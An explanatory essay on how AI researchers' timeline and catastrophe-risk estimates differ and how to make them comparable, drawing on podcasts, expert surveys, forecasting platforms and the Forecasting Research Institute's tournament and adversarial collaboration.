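# Comparing researchers' beliefs about AI timelines, and whether a spread of estimates is good for the field

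## What a timeline estimate is and why the differences matter

An AI timeline estimate is a person's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact on the world. AI safety researchers use these estimates to choose projects and careers, and funders and governments use them to judge how long they have to prepare. The estimates differ a great deal, even between people who work on the same problems and read the same papers. Estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe also differ a great deal among these people.

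One such difference came up in April 2020 in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. The host, Lucas Perry, interviewed two researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Buck Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They agreed about much of the field's research, but when Perry asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss), Shah said about 5% and Shlegeris said 50%. Later, Shah put even odds on AI arriving by 2050, and Shlegeris by around 2040.

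These numbers are old now, and neither man held his firmly even then. Shlegeris (2020), *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, is the edited transcript of a talk he gave that January. (A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute.) In the preface, he warned that his beliefs about AI risk had changed over the past year and that in another year he expected to think many of the things he had said were "dumb". On the podcast, he admitted that he had not redone his calculations since he last changed his mind about the inputs.

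Shah added conditions to his 5% estimate as he went along. He assumed a gradual takeoff, in which AI abilities grow without a sudden jump, and that people already worried about the long-term future would keep working on safety. He would have said 10% if he had assumed a sudden jump. He had also partly anchored on his own figure from an earlier interview, which Asya Bergal reported for the research group AI Impacts. Her report gave his estimate as a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without extra intervention. In the discussion under the report, Shah asked readers not to take this number too seriously, because he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day.

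That remark gives a rough way to judge the gap between Shah and Shlegeris. The variation in Shah's own estimate corresponds to a risk of somewhere between 5% and 20%, on a question that leaves out the extra safety work, and Shlegeris's 50% is well outside that range. The gap in dates looks much less solid. Bergal also summarised Shah as giving about even odds of human-level AI within two decades by one particular route, a training process that mimics how babies learn. Taken at face value, that means Shah gives at least even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, which is Shlegeris's date. The wording is Bergal's and Shah may have meant something looser, but the two reports of Shah's view differ by as much as he and Shlegeris did on the podcast.

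### Reading a timeline estimate

The 5% and the 50% are credences, meaning the probabilities that people give to a claim. One number is enough to state a credence in "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" because that claim is either true or false. A timeline estimate is a distribution, because the event could come next year, in forty years or never, and an honest forecaster gives some probability to each. The probabilities for all the possible years, plus the probability that the event never happens, add up to 100%.

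Here is a made-up one, for a forecaster at the end of 2026.

| Period | Probability that the event comes in this period | Probability that it has come by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 50% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 70% |
| 2051–2070 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | – |

The right-hand column is a running total of the middle one. It reaches 50% at the end of 2040, so 2040 is the forecaster's median year, meaning she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened by then. Forecasters quote the median more often than the average date, partly because they can't calculate an average when some of the probability is assigned to "never".

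The 80% interval runs from the year when the running total reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%. Here that is 2030 to 2070. She gives a 10% chance to the years up to 2030 and a 10% chance to a date after 2070 or no date at all.

Dividing the middle column by the number of years in each row gives the average probability per year. It is highest from 2031 to 2035, at 5% per year. But she also thinks there is a 65% chance that the event comes after 2035 or never. So she could tell one audience that the early 2030s are the most likely time and another that the event probably won't happen before 2036, and both statements would match the table. Some public disagreements about timelines may only be differences in how people describe similar estimates.

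A second forecaster might share the first's median of 2040 but give 10% by 2037 and 90% by 2044. Anyone who heard only the medians would think the two agreed. Yet if a project will produce results at the end of 2035, the first forecaster sees a 35% chance that it comes too late, and the second sees less than 10%. Shah and Shlegeris gave medians without intervals, so their ten-year gap could be between two narrow distributions that barely overlap or two wide ones that mostly do. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues against single-year estimates for a similar reason, that the uncertainty is too large to express with one number.

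### What the date is a date for

A distribution means little until the forecaster specifies the event, which is often artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Sources differ on how much of that work it must do, how well and at what cost, and these differences can move a date by years. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

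Transformative AI and AGI could arrive at different times. On the podcast, Shlegeris took transformative AI to mean AI with at least as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution, and he found it plausible that AI no cleverer than an octopus would qualify. If so, transformative AI could arrive well before AGI. Someone could also believe that AGI will exist for some years before it changes very much, because of slow adoption, high costs or regulation.

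Neither guest said exactly what would count as AGI when he gave his date, so some of the gap between 2040 and 2050 may come from the guests having different events in mind. Estimates from different years can also differ in this way. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. That sounds earlier than both podcast answers from 2020, but those were about AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

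### Why the number matters for work

Different kinds of research take very different amounts of time to become useful. A doctorate or a book takes several years, and a new research field may take more than a decade. On the made-up distribution above, a book that starts to have influence at the end of 2030 has a 10% chance of arriving after the event it was meant to prepare for. For a research field that matures in 2040, the chance is 50%.

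Quick work runs the opposite risk. A fix for a fault in today's systems helps a lot if those systems, or similar ones, are the ones that matter. If the event comes in 2050, engineers may by then build AI on other principles, in which case the fix will have helped little. The leverage of a project in a given scenario is how much difference a unit of work on it makes there, and a researcher has to weigh both this leverage and the probability of each scenario. Ord thinks that slow investments such as building a field keep much of their expected value despite the chance that they come too late.

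The probability a person assigns to catastrophe affects the same choices. If a talented person puts it at 5%, she might reasonably decide to spend her career on another problem. That decision is hard to defend if she puts it at 50%, unless she thinks nothing she could do would help.

### One's own conclusions and other people's

Fairly recent vocabulary separates a researcher's own reading of the evidence from the estimate she holds after considering what her colleagues believe. Suppose she works through the evidence and arrives at a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. She then learns that several people whose judgement she respects say 60%, and she moves to 35%. The 20% is her independent impression, which some writers call an inside view. It is what she concludes from the evidence and arguments before giving weight to other people's conclusions. The 35% is her all-things-considered view, which does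 give them weight. Moving towards a view because someone else holds it is called deference.

A researcher's independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. If a colleague persuades her with an argument about computing costs, her independent impression changes without her deferring to him. She defers only when she changes her view simply because he believes something.

*Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the same distinction, requiring that the process that forms the belief exclude deference. The entry traces the idea to April 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained in a blog comment that there was no accepted name for the opinion each person held before factoring in everyone else's. Without a name, people seldom say whether they are reporting that opinion or the one they hold after factoring in other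 people's. Shah did specify this at one point on the podcast. When asked about sudden and gradual takeoff, he reported only his own model and warned listeners that a few hours with someone from MIRI would probably shift his view.

### What people believe and what they work on

Researchers can have different credences, which is diversity of belief, or pursue different lines of work whatever they believe, which is diversity of practice. People tend to work on what they think will succeed, but the 2020 conversation includes several cases where the two kinds of diversity did not go together.

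One example concerns factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break any task worth caring about into pieces small enough for a person to do in a day or even a few minutes. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on it. Shlegeris gave it a 30% to 50% chance of basically working out. Shah called this perfectly reasonable, and said that after a day's thought he might put it anywhere between 20% and 80%. They hardly disagreed about the odds, but they leaned towards different research. Shlegeris wanted enthusiasts to form small teams and compete with Ought, the organisation then studying the question. Shah thought he might be more excited about universality, the attempt to ensure that whoever trains an AI system knows everything the system knows.

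Shlegeris was very pessimistic about ambitious value learning, the attempt to have an AI system learn human preferences well enough to act on them in the world at large, but he still wanted people to research it. He thought much of the engineering would also be useful for less ambitious systems, such as one that learns a person's taste in music, and that there was some chance he was wrong about the ambitious version. A researcher who took up his suggestion could treat "ambitious value learning is possible" as a working hypothesis, acting on it in her work without having to believe it more likely than not.

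Researchers who all give an approach a 30% chance of success can still divide their labour sensibly, and researchers whose credences range from 5% to 50% can still crowd into one research programme because that is where the jobs are. A survey of their beliefs will not show which has happened. A good argument for exploring several approaches at once is therefore not yet an argument for wanting researchers to disagree about the odds. Disagreement might still matter for motivation. Few people will give ten years to an idea they expect to fail, and if that is so, real disagreement may be the easiest way to keep unpopular work staffed. This is a claim about how researchers behave, and evidence could count against it.

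### What is in dispute

A wide spread of estimates can be a symptom of poor knowledge and also keep a field from relying entirely on one guess. Shah and Shlegeris had largely the same literature in front of them. If that literature supports roughly one answer, at least one of them was far from it, and a funder who hears 5% and 50% from two well-informed people learns mostly that being well informed does not settle the question. But a field whose members all agreed on 5% might neglect precautions that look worthwhile only at 50%, and discover the mistake late.

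A separate dispute concerns whose probabilities should guide a researcher's choice of work. Someone with no view of her own might sensibly adopt 27.5%, the midpoint between the two podcast answers. Shah or Shlegeris would find that number awkward to act on, because each based his own figure on a picture of how events would go, and neither had a picture that led to 27.5%. But researchers who ignore a colleague who has read as much and thought as hard are favouring their own judgement only because it is theirs.

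Views can converge because of new evidence, a good argument, or copying. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices one after another, so their own evidence no longer reaches anyone else and their agreement looks stronger than it is. A reader of Bergal's report worried about this. Bergal had called Shah's 90% unusually high without citing figures for other researchers, and the reader feared that newcomers would conclude that the important people were all pessimists and copy their view. Bergal replied that her claim was an impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were already concerned about AI risk.

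Two estimates can agree because people reached them independently or because one person copied the other, and the dates alone don't show which. Perry mentioned surveys whose respondents put the halfway point at about 2050 when he asked Shah about dates. Shah also gave 2050, but said the match felt like an accident because the surveys had played no part in his estimate.

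## Making two researchers' estimates comparable

Before asking why two people's dates differ, it helps to check that the dates answer the same question. The first step is to settle which event both people are forecasting, and the second is to find out what each assumes about the rest of the world. The next is to ask each for several points on their distribution and record when they gave the estimate. The order matters because later steps don't correct earlier mistakes. Even careful distributions can't be compared if they are for different events.

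### The event

The best evidence on how much estimates depend on the event being forecast comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times since 2016. She and her colleagues ask some researchers who have published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and ask others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the newest round, respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

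These dates are the wrong way round. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations in the 2022 round, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 round. The gap therefore narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

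The review attributes the gap to adoption, since full automation of labour also requires companies to put the machines to work. But Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when occupations would become automatable, which can be decades before anyone automates them. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for generations, and suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard. Grace's team say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it.

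Whatever the cause, changing the wording of the question moved the answer from one population of researchers by half a century or more, so a ten-year gap between two people who each said "AGI" is weak evidence that they disagree. The effect of wording also makes selective quotation possible. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found evidence that people report the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

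The forecasting site Metaculus has a smaller gap of the same kind, but in the expected direction. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters). "The Metaculus date for AGI" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which question it refers to.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 said AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be careful with the term, because a person who says AGI is here and a person who says 2042 may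 have the same opinion of today's systems.

Sometimes the forecaster hasn't defined the event well enough for anyone to disagree with the date. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write a more precise, testable version of the prediction before giving it about a 6% chance. This is a useful way to disagree in public, but the 6% applies to Redwood's version. If people at Anthropic had a lower bar in mind, the two forecasts disagree less than they appear to.

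Which forecaster a person agrees with can depend on the milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes separate dates for several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader said they were closer to Kokotajlo on coding and closer to Lifland on superintelligence. After looking at the numbers again, the reader said they were close to Lifland on both coding and expert-level AI, but expected the automated coder somewhat earlier than Lifland did and expert-level AI somewhat later.

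An imprecise event can be more useful to forecast than a precise one. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected in the comments that milestones like this can't be measured. People could argue for years about whether an AI "could" take over, just as they have argued about whether AGI exists. Ord's example milestones might also arrive at quite different times.

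Ord agreed that they were vague and might not coincide. But he replied that he wants to know the deadline for work on AI risk, and he knew of no crisp definition that serves that purpose. If he forecast the year when AI can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that year relates to the deadline. He would also have to worry about the last few jobs, which have little to do with the danger, and some of which might stay human because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

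That is a good reason to use the milestone for planning, but not for finding out whether Ord disagrees with a colleague. If two people use his definition and give dates ten years apart, they could differ about AI progress or about what it takes to seize power. One remedy is to ask both when they expect something checkable, such as the remote-jobs milestone, and how long after that they expect the event they care about.

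### The conditions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive if nobody slows development down differs from one that allows for wars, laws and pauses, and forecasters don't always notice which they are giving. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this. Their supplementary notes implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly excluded them. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

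Before that, a reader who compared two members of the group may have been comparing a forecast that allowed for government intervention with one that didn't. That difference alone can move a median. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, so his median falls before that date. Suppose someone accepts his number if there is no slowdown, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the event past January 2030. Their chance by that date is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so their median falls after it, even if they agree with Halstead about everything technical.

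Two estimates from the same researcher can differ because they assume different conditions, even if the researcher hasn't changed his mind. Rohin Shah put the risk of catastrophe at 10% in his interview with AI Impacts and 5% on the Future of Life Institute podcast, but he hadn't become more optimistic. For the 10% estimate, he assumed no extra intervention from longtermists, people who give priority to the long-run future. For the 5% estimate, he assumed that they did intervene, so he expected their work to halve the risk. Someone who took 10% as his overall estimate would overstate his view of the risk by a factor of two and miss how much he expected that work to help.

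His 5% estimate also assumed a gradual takeoff. For a sudden one, his estimate was 10%. On his own model, he thought a gradual takeoff was 95% likely if AGI came within a couple of decades, and perhaps 80% likely if it took three to five decades. Using the 80% figure, his overall risk estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. Removing the condition he kept forgetting to mention therefore raises his estimate by only about one percentage point, which explains almost none of the gap between his estimate and Buck Shlegeris's 50%.

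### Converting a conditional median

If an estimate depends on a condition whose probability is also given, simple arithmetic can remove the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The results appeared in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree that such AI exists before 2100. The median arrival year, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050.

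It would be easy to report this as "experts give even odds of AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The chance of arrival by 2050 is the chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. It is the year by which the conditional distribution reaches 62.5%, which is the 50% target divided by the 80% probability of the condition (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). The two panel medians don't determine that year, but a rough guess is possible. If the second half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the distribution would gain the extra 12.5 points in a quarter of that time, which gives 2062 or 2063. Forecasters usually give more probability to nearer decades than to distant ones, which would make the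 answer somewhat earlier.

The 40% is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 date are medians across a panel and may come from different people.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The median of the first column is 80%. The median of the second is 50%, so this small panel would also report a conditional median of 2050. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own answers for 2050 is 25%. Other combinations of figures would put that median above 40%. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each person's figures before taking the median. A reader who has only the two summary numbers should treat the 40% as a rough figure.

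The same step is unnecessary for a single forecaster whose two numbers both come from her, as long as she is consistent.

### Several points on each distribution

The third step is to ask for more than the median. Adding the two ends of the 80% interval is enough for most purposes.

Ord thinks much of the argument about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who are worried about AI risk or excited about AI often stress that AI could transform the world within a few years. They may not expect this to happen, but the chance is large enough to matter. More cautious people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord accepts both claims. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years of March 2026, and his median is 2038.

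He makes the same point about three forecasters who estimated in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different medians, but their distributions had a similar shape and overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Two researchers' intervals can overlap widely even when they disagree about the next few years, though. Kokotajlo's latest distribution in Ord's essay, for expert-level AI, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own interval, for transformative AI, runs from 3 to 100 years, so from about 2029 to 2126. The intervals share more than two decades, but Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance by January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends, and Ord's reaches only 10% at about that time. Some of this gap arises because they are forecasting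 different events. The rest is a disagreement that would matter to anyone with a three-year project, and neither the medians nor the overlapping intervals show it.

The way a person is asked for these points can change their answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the two forms of the question used in the AI Impacts surveys. In the fixed-years form, respondents give a probability for each of several dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

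A consistent person's answers to both forms would lie on one curve. If she says the chance reaches 50% in 20 years, she should also answer 50% when asked for the chance within 20 years. But respondents' answers to the fixed-years form have tended to imply later dates, so many people in her position would give a lower figure. If one researcher says "30% by 2046" and another says "my median is 2046", the form of the question could account for part of the difference. It is safer to ask both people in both forms, show them any mismatch, and let them decide which answer they meant.

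A group's results should also separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Adamczewski combined the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations and took the median respondent at each date, who gave automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year span measures the uncertainty of one representative person. Neither it nor a single median shows how much respondents disagreed. For 2048 alone, a quarter of them gave automation a 1% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

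In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents say AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five years, so 66% chose one of these three answers. It would be a related mistake to read this share as a 66% chance of AGI within five years, because each respondent might have been barely more confident in their answer than in the next option.

### The date of the estimate

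An estimate can go out of date quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their earlier estimates were only about three months old. The two were roughly two years apart both times, but a reader who compared Kokotajlo's new date with Lifland's old one would have found a gap of more than three years, about a year and a half of which came from using Lifland's outdated estimate.

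A published date may not match its forecasters' current estimates. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the group published in 2025, takes its year from Kokotajlo. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but they kept the timeline because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Critics who attack the authors for predicting 2027 overlook that none of them had that year as a median when the scenario came out.

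The date to record for an estimate is when people gave it, which for a survey may be long before publication. AI Impacts collected the answers for its newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio. The April 2026 review of forecasting methods came out between those dates, and its newest large survey was still the 2023 round. That round's estimate of 2047 for every task was already two and a half years old.

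### Comparing what remains

The table applies these steps to the newest estimates. The "other points" are percentiles where the forecaster gave them. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were slightly earlier after its August update than in April.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median | Other points | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Unclear | Mid-2028 | – | April 2026 |
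| Lifland | Automated coder | Unclear | Mid-2030 | – | April 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | As fast as technically feasible | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unclear | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 | By March 2026 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | None stated | 2038 | 80% interval: about 2029 to 2126 | March 2026 |
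| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None stated | August 2028 | – | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | None stated | October 2032 | – | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 | About 40% by 2050 without the condition | April–May 2026 |
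| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | Same | Arrives before 2100 | 2047 | – | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 | – | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every occupation fully automatable | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 | – | December 2024 |

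The medians range from 2028 to 2098, but few pairs of rows can be compared cleanly. The cleanest comparison is between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and its superforecasters, who forecast the same event on the same condition in the same survey. Their medians are only three years apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland also made their forecasts in the same month and for the same event, the automated coder. Their dates are two years apart, but they may have made different assumptions about slowdowns.

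For other pairs of estimates, we can work out the direction of the disagreement but not its size. The AI Impacts date for every task is 2042, and the institute's date is 2050. The institute's event looks easier, since it leaves out mainly physical occupations. Its estimate is also newer, and the AI Impacts date for every task has moved earlier with each survey. Both differences should have made the institute's date the earlier one, so adjusting for them makes the disagreement bigger. Removing the institute's condition makes it bigger still.

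Matching the wording of the questions might make the comparison fairer. The institute asked about occupations, and AI Impacts gets much later dates when it asks about occupations too. Compared with AI Impacts' date of 2098 for occupations, the institute's experts look early. But both groups would need to answer the same question before anyone could safely say which expects AI sooner.

Researchers' estimates vary even when they answer the same question, at least for catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used 1,321 researchers' answers to a single question from the 2023 survey, about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

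The respondents read the same question but may have assumed different conditions. The question has no deadline, and they had to decide how much safety work to assume. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the survey's scenarios left unclear what the AI could do and when. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is a reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers comparable.

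But vagueness can explain only part of the disagreement. Shah's figure changed by a factor of two each time he assumed either no extra safety work or a sudden takeoff. Unstated conditions with effects of that size could turn 5% into 10% or 20%, but not near 0% into 70%. Researchers at those two extremes must therefore disagree about AI itself, or about how people will respond to it.

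## Finding what a disagreement rests on

If two researchers answer the same question under the same conditions and still differ, they can next look for which of their beliefs produces the difference. One way is to split the forecast into steps. Each person estimates the probability of every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities to get a total. Then they swap one estimate at a time and see how much the gap between their totals narrows.

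Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, forecast whether AI will double the rate of technological progress by 2040. They agree to split the forecast into three steps.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Ana's total with Ben's answer | Ben's total with Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do nearly all of an AI engineer's work by 2032 | 80% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 2. If so, AI matches people across most cognitive work by 2036 | 75% | 50% | 32% | 9% |
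| 3. If so, enough organisations use it to double the rate of progress by 2040 | 80% | 20% | 12% | 24% |
| All three | 48% | 6% | – | – |

Ana's and Ben's estimates are 42 percentage points apart. Their main crux is the third step, how fast organisations take AI up. If Ana adopted Ben's answer to that step, her total would fall from 48% to 12%, closing 36 points of the gap. Adopting his answer to the first step, how soon AI will write its own code, would close only 12 points and leave them 30 apart.

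The result depends on whose forecast they start from. Putting Ana's answer to the third step into Ben's forecast raises his total from 6% to 24%, which closes only 18 points of the gap. Because the steps multiply, changing one of them moves the total more when the others are likely. Comparing ratios avoids this problem. Ana's total is eight times Ben's, and her answers to the three steps are 1.33, 1.5 and 4 times his. A factor of eight is three doublings and a factor of four is two, so on this scale the third step accounts for two thirds of the disagreement, whichever forecast they start from.

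The method only works if the people who disagree supply the numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom), the informal name for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, into four component probabilities. It offers sets of components that match well-known researchers' totals, which range from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. But many sets give the same total, so a set that an economist picked to fit LeCun's total can't show which component LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about.

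### The persuasion tournament

Before looking for cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument alone would bring people's views closer together. It ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some of them experts on AI or other threats to humanity and the rest superforecasters. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

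The AI experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For AI catastrophes more broadly, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

The two groups often disagreed less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than either group expected.

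The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. AI may have been an exception. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

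If those figures are right, the experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups had thought most of what happened was unlikely. Superforecasters would then have a reason to be less confident in their sense of how fast AI is advancing. They have much less reason to change their view of extinction, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

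Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants had not engaged enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their next study partly to test these complaints.

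### Eight weeks of argument

The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped choose them. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the human population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

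The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

By the end, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates.

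Argument probably accounts for less than that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. Those three might have lowered their estimates just as much without meeting a sceptic.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the stalemate. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists people wrote for their opponents largely matched the opponents' own. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

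The lists also show a weakness in splitting a forecast into steps. Sceptics argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong, and concerned participants argued that survival needs many things to go right. Suppose catastrophe requires five failures, each 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Now suppose survival requires five safeguards to hold, each also 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The choice of which steps to list can therefore greatly change the forecast, even when the estimate for each step is the same. Anyone who uses this method should calculate the chances of catastrophe and survival separately and check that they add up to 100%.

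Such limited movement is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Few had abandoned their original theory.

A survey of AI experts gives more support to the idea that sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Those least familiar with them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Field also found two camps, as *The Economics of p(doom)* describes. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they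 can't.

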